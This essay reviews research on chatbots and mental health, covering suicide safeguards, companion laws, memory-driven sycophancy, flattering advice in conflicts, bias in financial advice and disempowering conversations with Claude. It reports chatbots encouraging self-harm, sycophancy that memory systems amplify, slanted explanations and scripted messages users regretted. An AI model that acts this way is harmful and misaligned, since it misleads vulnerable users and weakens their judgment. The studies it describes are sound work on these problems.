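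Surveys can reach people whose experiences never made the news. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported this more often. These numbers are alarming even if many of the incidents were minor, but they depend on what a teenager counts as encouragement, which could range from a direct suggestion to a clumsy reply in a horror story.

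### People who say a chatbot helped

*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues against treating chatbots as companions, but it cites research in which Replika users said, by contrast, that the chatbot had eased their suicidal thoughts. Some people in Mental Health UK's poll also said a chatbot had helped them avoid a crisis.

Like the families' accounts, these survey answers can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The two kinds of evidence also miss different people. Someone who died can't answer a survey about whether Replika helped, and a newspaper is unlikely to report that a student felt desperate, talked to a chatbot and went to class the next day. So user surveys tend to make chatbots look safer than they are, and news reports tend to make them look more dangerous.

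Chatbots probably contribute to some suicides and prevent others. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing suicide attempts among similar people with and without access to a chatbot, and the groups would have to be huge because attempts are rare. Until someone does that, lawsuits and accounts from grateful users can't establish whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.

### Helplines and long conversations

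The oldest safeguard is crisis routing. Software checks messages for signs of danger, and the chatbot then shows a helpline number or urges the person to contact someone they trust. The aim is to connect them with a human who can take action that a chatbot can't, such as a clinician who can have a patient held for their own safety in an emergency.

Fortune described an August 2025 study of how chatbots answered questions about suicide. Mehrotra, one of the researchers, said the chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline. A referral is a reasonable minimum, but it helps only if the person uses it. If OpenAI's count is right, Adam Raine received more than 100 of them.

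The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested conversations with several turns, the kind people have with a chatbot they treat as a companion. After the Raines sued, OpenAI said that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. One likely reason is that the model processes a late message about suicide together with hours of earlier conversation, which may include a claim that the questions are for a novel.

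Simple arithmetic makes long conversations risky even if the safeguard never weakens. Suppose that a chatbot replies safely to 99% of dangerous messages, and that each failure is independent of the others. Then

chance of no unsafe reply in n messages = 0.99ⁿ.

If each reply has a 99% chance of being safe, regardless of the others, the chance that every reply is safe falls to 90% over ten messages and 37% over 100. A person who talks about suicide or self-harm every night for months will therefore probably get at least one unsafe reply, even from a chatbot that would do very well on a test of single questions. The risk is higher if failures become more likely as the conversation goes on.

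### Changing how models respond

Companies have also retrained their models to respond better to distress. In the October 2025 report that gave its crisis rates, OpenAI said that an updated GPT‑5 met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It said the model's reliability in long conversations was above 95%. These results are good evidence of improvement, but OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test. The test also measures only what the model writes, so a study of users would be needed to show whether they are safer.

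A stricter model can also fail people by leaving them feeling cut off. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who had shown strong emotion to a chatbot and run into its guardrails: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." They also note that users go to forums to trade ways of getting around restrictions. A model that refuses dangerous requests but keeps talking with the person would avoid some of these problems, though this is harder to do well than sending a fixed message. Most general assistants also lack staff who can step in, as staff did in the Therabot trial.

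### Parents, age checks and breaks

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, restrict how the teenager uses the chatbot, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. The alerts address a gap, since the Raines found their son's conversations only after his death. They work only if a parent sets up the controls, the teenager keeps using the linked account, and the software recognises the danger in time. The teenagers most at risk may be the least likely to have a parent who does this, and there is little public evidence on how often an alert has led to help.

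Age checks are meant to apply such protections without waiting for a parent. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has used account details and behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18, and it turns on the teenage settings for those it judges to be. Any estimate will miss some teenagers and restrict some adults, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Even a perfect check would add no protection for adults, who were the subject of 34 of the 51 articles about ChatGPT in Hudon's review.

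Break reminders have the weakest case as suicide prevention. They interrupt long sessions, which might help someone who would otherwise chat all night. But New York's law requires companion services to remind users only every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and a crisis can develop much faster. A person who talks for an hour before school and two hours after dinner might never see a reminder.

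Character.AI went further than other companies. It improved its detection of harmful content in October 2024, and a year later announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats from 25 November 2025 and limit them to two hours a day until then. The company steered them towards making videos and stories instead. If the age checks work, this removes the risk on that app. But teenagers can still use a general assistant, and we can't tell from the change alone whether fewer of them came to harm.

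Losing an AI companion can also hurt users, as reactions to the changes to Replika and GPT‑4o showed. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* adds that in rare cases, such as delusional attachment, the loss could cause more serious harm than grief. Companies closing a service therefore have reason to give users notice and offer human help, though this risk does little to justify keeping a 13-year-old on the service.

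### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and on 4 November the court approved rules for selling the business (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December the company announced the winner of the auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition that bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney will pay $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the technology. The court still has to approve both deals, at a hearing on 7–8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

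Character.ai's bankruptcy sale includes 21 million user accounts, and $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash (The News International, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business*, 2026). The buyer is also getting users' conversations with characters they trusted. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions on the handling of user data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract for bidders. The company has since said that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the buyer.

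A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves families with unsettled claims to seek a share of whatever money is left, alongside its other creditors. Even a family that could prove its case might recover little, and the evidence might never come before a jury.

### Which laws reach general assistants?

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for "companions", which raises the question of whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini count.

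| Law or bill | Status | Main requirements | Does it reach general assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI, keep a protocol for suicidal content, report to the state each year | Probably, if the assistant can sustain a relationship |
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, remind them every three hours that it is not human | Disputable, because it exempts some productivity tools |
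| China's rules on human-like AI services | Draft of December 2025 | Hand over to a human when a user talks of suicide, remind users to take breaks | Yes, where a service simulates a personality and engages users emotionally |
| US GUARD Act | Before the full Senate since April 2026 | Ban companions for minors, check ages, disclose that the chatbot is not human | The ban covers companions only; the age checks, as introduced, cover chatbots generally |

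California's definition covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes those that serve only purposes such as customer service or productivity. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, an assistant that remembers its users and talks warmly about their personal problems seems to fit, even if most people use it for work. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, so courts may have to decide whether such assistants are covered.

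New York's definition depends more on design and marketing. It covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could claim that exemption, but the claim is harder to defend if the company advertises the assistant's memory and personality. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the fines go to suicide prevention.

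In April 2026 California's legislature was considering two further child-safety bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 25, 2026* (2026). China's requirements in the table come from the draft, so anyone who has to comply will need to check the final text.

Laws that cover only chatbots sold as companions would have applied to the app Sewell Setzer used but not to ChatGPT, which Adam Raine opened to do his homework. Laws that cover every chatbot might require adults to prove their age even for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet. A narrower option is to require any chatbot, whatever its maker built it for, to respond safely once a user mentions suicide. That rule would still not help someone like the woman in Seattle, who was asking about her medicine, according to her parents.

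## What personal details do to a chatbot's answers

The same advice about a medicine can be safe for one person and deadly for another. Without personal details, a chatbot can only answer for an average person, so these details help it give better answers. But they can also reveal which answer the user would like, and training on people's approval may have made the chatbot more likely to give that answer. Anyone who shares personal details when using a chatbot to reason is exposed to both effects. Researchers have mostly measured them separately, so it is hard to say which is larger.

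### Two details about one quarrel

Suppose Nora, the invented user who has quarrelled with her sister, asks a chatbot whether to ring her or wait for an apology. Given no other details, the chatbot might suggest waiting until they have both calmed down, which is reasonable advice for most quarrels.

If Nora adds that their father comes home from hospital on Friday and someone has to stay with him, the answer should change. A good reply would tell her to ring today, settle who will look after him, and leave the quarrel for later.

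If Nora instead adds, "My sister has always tried to control me," the chatbot might reply that she is right to protect herself and owes her sister nothing until she gets an apology. But Nora has only added her opinion of her sister, which is what she most needs someone to question. She has told the chatbot nothing new about Friday or the phone call.

The hospital date would matter whichever sister asked, and anyone could check it. Nora's opinion may also be right, but the chatbot could weigh it only if she described what her sister had done.

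### From a chat to a stored profile

A remark like Nora's can also affect a conversation months later, if the software has stored it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) divide a memory system into three steps. In extraction, a language model reads a conversation and writes short notes about it. Retrieval then selects the notes relevant to a new question, and formatting presents them to the chatbot, for example as a bulleted list above the question.

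Companies sell such systems to developers who want to add memory to a chatbot. One system, Mem0, stores memories as plain sentences. Another, Zep, links them in a network, and a third, MemOS, adds details such as the period a memory applies to. In one set of tests, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 memories per conversation, or about 47 tokens.

Notes this short leave a lot out. Suppose that when Nora complained about her sister, the chatbot answered that someone who does most of the hospital visits may simply be exhausted. The extraction step might reduce the exchange to "User feels controlled by her sister." If Nora later asks for help planning Christmas, the model receives that line without the reply that questioned her complaint or any sign that she made it on a bad evening.

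Other systems build up a profile of the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had a model extract a profile from people's conversations, reading 5,000 tokens at a time. They then gave chatbots the profile and told them to personalise their replies. The researchers built their own memory system because companies don't make theirs available through the interfaces that researchers use. ChatGPT's memory may therefore behave differently.

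### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts about things like food and travel, ending each request with a question like "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the person asking had done anything wrong.

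The models answered first without context, then with a student's real conversations, and then with a student's memory profile. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
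| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a memory profile, Gemini sided with the user in more than seven cases out of ten, up from about three without one. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not change significantly, which suggests that personal context does not always make a model more agreeable.

The results don't support the idea that the models agreed more because the profiles revealed what each student wanted to hear. The researchers also tested the models with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, generated by another chatbot. These contained nothing about the students, yet they raised agreement by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In the two models the students rated, a better understanding of a student's personality did not go with more agreement. Jain and colleagues suspect that the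 instruction to personalise had more influence than the facts in the profile, but only the profiles came with that instruction, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

How well a model understood the user did matter for political explanations. Students rated how closely the models' explanations of policy matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the models the students' conversations made no difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it had inferred nothing. A chatbot can therefore slant an explanation towards a user's views without openly agreeing with them.

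The sample was small and consisted entirely of students. The ten conflicts also had nothing to do with the students' own lives, so their conversations were unlikely to improve the advice. The experiment therefore measured how personal context can make advice worse but missed most of the ways it can help.

### How a correction gets lost

Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, tested how memory affects a chatbot's answers to questions that have accepted answers. Their benchmark, MIST, has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each, they had two language models act out a conversation in which a user states a mistaken belief and sticks to it while an assistant politely corrects it. A chatbot then answered the question with no context, with the full conversation, or with only the memories stored by one of three memory systems, Mem0, MemOS or Zep.

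The researchers counted how often the mistaken belief changed a right answer:

sycophancy rate = right answers that switched to the user's wrong answer ÷ all answers that were right without context.

These are the rates for the moral dilemmas.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
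| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The rates were much lower in science and medicine. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% to 4.3%, and the largest increase was Qwen's, from 3.5% to 14.4%. One model, MiniMax, did slightly better with MemOS than with the full conversation. Models are probably harder to sway on questions with a textbook answer. Most personal decisions don't have one, so the results on moral dilemmas may be a better guide to how models handle those decisions.

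Bensal and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find out which step was responsible. The rate was 27.7% when they put the stored memories above a moral dilemma with almost no accompanying instructions, and 12.6% when they put the full conversation there instead. Only the content differed, so the extraction step had caused much of the increase. The rate rose to 21.4% when they introduced the full conversation as a set of memories, so presentation mattered too.

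The extraction step tended to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate was 43.7% if the assistant had agreed with the user in the original conversation and 42.1% if it had firmly disagreed, so the disagreement had almost no effect on later answers. Zep stores more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had objected. The user's reply made a larger difference, with Mem0's rate dropping to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction.

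Memory can also preserve a user's correct belief. When the simulated user had been right about a science question that the model first got wrong, the stored memories led the model to the right answer 38–43% of the time. With the full conversation instead, it reached the right answer 40% of the time.

The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0, using the moral dilemmas. Warning the model that memories might be opinions or misconceptions cut the rate from 41.0% to 26.5%, but the model did slightly worse on a separate test of remembering facts. Including the assistant's messages in the extraction step cut the rate to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a short prose summary of what both sides had said worked best. It cut the rate to 12.8% and slightly improved memory for facts, even though the summaries were about the same length as the notes.

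None of these is ready for use in a product. The second method often recorded the assistant's correction as something the user believed. The summaries couldn't reconcile old information with new, so they would probably get worse as conversations accumulated. Even with the best remedy, the rate was twice that of the full conversation.

The dilemmas came from a collection that had excluded controversial norms, so deferring to the user's moral views is harder to defend here than on questions where reasonable people differ. A more serious objection to the test is that it is close to a worst case. The conversations were simulated, and the later question was always the one the user had been wrong about. In ordinary use, most stored memories have nothing to do with the question at hand.

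Still, both studies found that, for Claude models in particular, full conversations did little harm and condensed versions did a lot. That is a reason to worry more about how the software condenses a conversation than about how much the user has revealed.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

If a stored detail leads a chatbot to take Nora's side, she may be less likely to ring her sister. In their most realistic experiment on flattering replies, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to each recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had modified the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of what the participant had done.

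People who talked to the endorsing version were more certain that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. In two further experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5–2 points for certainty about being right and 1–1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

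People also rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in the live conversations, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, which may explain part of the effect, though the researchers did not test this directly. Neither making the replies sound more machine-like nor telling people that the advice came from an AI protected their judgment. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, and participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

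The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore come from disapproval making people humbler as well as from flattery making them surer. Some participants may also have been right in their real conflicts, and the disapproving chatbot would have given them the worse advice. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation and did not follow up to see whether they apologised.

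These experiments did not use memory. Memory made no detectable difference to wellbeing in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but no one has tested the whole sequence from a stored opinion to a damaged relationship.

### When missing facts make advice worse

Leaving out personal details also has risks. Skipping breakfast is harmless for most people but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a "user-specific unsafe response" as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. Ordinary safety tests can miss such responses because they don't account for who will act on the answer.

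In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to general questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model rated the safety of each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a person with a detailed profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles. The answers averaged about 5 out of 7, or "safe", for a generic user. The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people, such as someone with a low income, heavy debts and a chronic illness. For people with few vulnerabilities, the answers were rated at least as safe as for a generic user.

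The team then added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. For the most vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the rating for a generic user. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention. The two lists largely overlapped, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts on health questions. People seem to have a fair idea of what an adviser needs to know, although what they say they would disclose may differ from what they type.

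Other benchmarks found larger gains. For *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), Wu, Sun and colleagues wrote or collected 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, relationships and careers, each with up to ten facts about the user, such as age, job and emotional state. When six models received these facts, their average safety score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. In *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark for students, background information improved scores in all 15 areas of risk, and facts about emotions and education helped most. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found a similar improvement in eight models that answer questions about pictures. Without background, these models could spot an obvious hazard but failed to connect it to the user's vulnerability.

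The studies of safety and sycophancy measured different qualities, which may be why their findings seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues scored replies for sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well they suited the user. A reply that warmly took Nora's side and mentioned her circumstances could do well on the last two. A higher score therefore shows that the model used the background, and probably that it identified more dangers, but the model may also have become more agreeable. Language models did at least some of the scoring, and Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their model's ratings against those of human experts. The best test would score the same replies for both safety and sycophancy.

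Some personal facts improve a chatbot's answers much more than others. Wu and colleagues built an assistant that chooses which facts to ask about and decides when it has enough to answer. It asked an average of 2.7 questions per user and improved safety scores by up to 31.6%. This approach could suit someone who wants useful advice without disclosing much about themselves, since the chatbot asks for what the decision requires instead of drawing on whatever it has stored.

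### Who is asking about money

A user's wording can reveal personal details they didn't mean to disclose, and those details can affect the answer. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice throughout their lives.

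The advice was mostly sound. It would have led nearly everyone over 30 to build up savings and more than 99% of people to invest in shares, mostly through diversified funds. But the results depended on who wrote the request. Simulated people who followed the advice given to women had about $60,000 (4%) less at age 60 than those who followed the advice given to men. The gap was about $46,000 between people with low and high financial literacy, and almost $100,000 between people who had never asked AI for financial advice and those who had.

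Part of the explanation is how much people told the chatbot. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that people with low financial literacy gave less information about their finances and got advice that was less personalised. A typical request might give only a starting sum and a monthly amount, according to MIT Sloan. When the researchers used a detailed request that set out the person's finances and the economic assumptions, the advice handled a job loss better but was no better at rebalancing investments.

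To separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording, the researchers took the 83% of requests that did not mention gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Requests that women had written led to a share of risky assets 0.92 percentage points lower, whichever label they carried. The label "woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points, whoever had written the request. Together that makes

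0.92 + 0.54 = 1.46 percentage points,

of which almost two thirds came from the wording and the rest from the label.

A lower share of risky assets means smaller losses in a crash but less growth on average, so it isn't necessarily worse advice. Choukhmane and colleagues can't tell whether the model's advice reflected a reasonable estimate of women's tolerance for risk or a stereotype. Either way, a user who mentions her gender in passing would have no reason to expect that to change the investment advice she gets.

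Users can withhold such details, but adding more relevant ones may also help. In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave 33 models requests that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds than men. When the requests included more information about the investor, the gap shrank but did not disappear. A model may rely more on a label when it has little other information, so facts relevant to the decision can make its answer less biased as well as more useful.

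## What relying on a chatbot for decisions does to people

The harm from slanted or wrong chatbot advice depends on how often people act on it and whether they would notice the problem. People who rely on a chatbot for long enough might also get worse at thinking without one.

### How often people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that area of their lives. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to spend 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT‑4o. A control group talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported how they felt and whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

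Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same.

The hobby group's answers show why self-report should be treated with caution. GPT‑4o made this group about two suggestions for every five exchanges, although the researchers had not told it to give advice. Many people probably did follow the suggestions, since it is easy to try a board game. But some may have wanted to seem cooperative, misremembered, or counted things they would have done anyway. People who had discussed a personal problem had the same reasons to say yes, so 75.6% is not the share of people whose behaviour the chatbot changed. The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups is a better guide to what the personal conversations added, though it also relies on self-report. A record of whether people had booked the appointment or sent the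 application would be more convincing.

The researchers also varied GPT‑4o's instructions. Some versions stressed safety, some gave specific steps instead of general advice, and some included the participant's personal details, such as their questionnaire answers. Only the personal details made a reliable difference. With them, 77.7% of participants said they followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without them. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use, where a chatbot may remember hundreds of conversations.

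People also reported following advice when a lot was at stake. The researchers had GPT‑4o itself rate how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of people said they had followed even the advice with high scores. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't rely on a chatbot any less when a mistake would do more harm. But following important advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad, and very little of it was. A filter replaced replies it flagged as potentially harmful before participants saw them, and a later check found that only 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one. The trial therefore can't show whether people, who often acted on reasonable advice, would also act on dangerous advice.

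The advice had no lasting benefit for people's wellbeing. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lower wellbeing than those who had chatted about a hobby, but the difference was no longer detectable by the follow-up. People whose chatbot had their personal details ended up with slightly higher wellbeing than those who got generic advice, but no higher than the hobby group. The personalization may only have offset the discomfort of talking about a problem.

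People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. The people who said they had followed it may have been more willing to make changes in their lives, or more inclined to report good results to the researchers.

A wellbeing questionnaire can also miss the benefits of good advice. Someone who gets a mole checked, or turns down a job with an unreliable employer, may be much better off without feeling any happier three weeks later. Because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

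### Is it better than advice from people?

People often prefer a chatbot's written advice to another person's. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum for help with self-discipline and recruited 161 raters whose jobs involve advising people, such as teaching, counselling and human resources. For each post, raters compared two highly ranked comments by Reddit users with replies from GPT‑4o and GPT‑5, without being told which was which. They rated the AI replies as clearer, more supportive, better suited to the person and more likely to work. The gap widened when they considered benefits over several months.

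The preference may be partly for polish. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise the top Reddit comments while keeping each writer's voice and main message. Raters put these revised comments first overall, ahead of revised GPT‑4o replies. The revision had lengthened the comments from an average of 113 words to 317, so they may have seemed more thorough. But raters preferred the revised GPT‑4o replies for long-term benefit.

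These studies measured how good the advice seemed to a third person. Nobody followed it, and the UK trial suggests that many people can like advice and follow it without their wellbeing improving. The human advice used for comparison was also limited, because a stranger on Reddit knows only what is in the post, while a friend may remember that the writer made the same plan last year and gave up after a week.

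### A million and a half conversations

The UK trial used short conversations that a filter had made safer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use, examining 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team used automated tools to read the conversations.

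They looked for three kinds of distortion, which Nora's quarrel with her sister can illustrate. If a chatbot persuades Nora, without evidence, that her sister is jealous of her, it has distorted her beliefs. If it persuades her to put protecting herself first when she cares more about keeping the family together, it has distorted her value judgment. If she sends an angry message it wrote that doesn't express what she cares about, it has distorted her action. This last kind can happen even if Nora sees the situation clearly and knows what matters to her.

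Nobody can determine Nora's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe for each relevant conversation. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
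|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild. Severe potential means something like confirming a delusion or taking over many decisions in different parts of someone's life. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, the two could still often disagree about whether a conversation was mild or moderate.

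The rates varied widely by topic. In the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, though Anthropic's chart shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The paper's figures were roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. Because so much of Claude's use is technical, an average across all conversations understates the risk for people who ask about their private lives.

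### Messages that "weren't me"

Where actions were at risk, the most common pattern was scripting. Users asked what to say to a partner, a relative or someone they were dating, and Claude supplied the whole message, in some cases with the number of hours to wait before replying. Users often accepted the text with a word like "perfect", reported back and asked for the next message.

The researchers describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had written or coached. Many came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me" or wishing they had trusted their instincts. Several described rejection or a worse conflict. If Nora let a chatbot write to her sister, the same could happen even if the message were polite, because her sister might respond to something Nora didn't mean.

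But this potential is not harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which becomes a problem only if the doctor's actions don't serve what the patient wants. For example, someone who struggles with written English might ask Claude to write a message to a landlord, then check that it says the right thing and send it. Claude has helped that person act on their own wishes.

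Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), and signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). The researchers found no such signs for value judgments. They treat these rates as lower bounds because people may never return to say that they regret something, and those with false beliefs usually don't know it. The classifier can also overcount.

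Distortion is harder to identify in value judgments. If a chatbot gives Nora a good argument for caring less about who apologises first, and she changes her mind, it may have distorted her values or helped her understand them. The definition of distortion depends on which values are authentically hers, and she may be unsure of that herself. A follow-up interview months later would help, because she could then say whether she still endorses her decision.

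### Why users like these conversations

Users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions than to other conversations. They were less likely to do so when there were signs that they had acted against their values or made a judgment they didn't stand by. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they continued to think the belief was true.

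These ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, so they may not represent users in general. The ratings may also reflect real help, since someone in a crisis may value a direct answer. Still, the result is a reason not to train a chatbot directly on user ratings, as OpenAI partly did before its April 2025 update. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using prompts designed to lead a chatbot into taking over. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest barely changed how often this happened.

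In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It isn't clear why. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to submit ratings about those mistakes, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private matters.

The users usually took an active part, asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic argues that making Claude less sycophantic would not be enough to solve this, because people can hand over their judgment to a chatbot that doesn't flatter them.

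### Handing over a task

People can rely on a chatbot in different ways. Omar, who plans everything with ChatGPT, is wondering whether to leave his job. He could hand over a task by asking how many months his savings would last. He could hand over the judgment by asking whether he should leave and following its answer. Or he could test his own view by writing down what he has decided and why, then asking what he has missed.

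Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading, and people have long done it with calculators and shopping lists. The worry is that they then get worse at the task. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with three experiments and 1,222 people in total. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions. Some had an assistant based on GPT‑5, which would give a complete answer if they typed "answer?". The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone three more questions.

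| Last three questions | Solved: after AI help | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI help | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's result is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed many more people from the group without AI and made that group look stronger. The second experiment avoided the problem by using a test given before anyone had AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

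The remaining gap may also reflect missed practice more than lost ability. People without AI had just practised on 11 fraction problems, while many of those with it had practised on almost none. Losing the assistant unexpectedly could also have annoyed them, and they faced no penalty for wrong answers. The researchers tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows over months.

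In the second experiment, people who mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. This suggests that asking for hints is safer, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had one. Neither group had used AI, so AI use can't explain the difference. The people who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more determined, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

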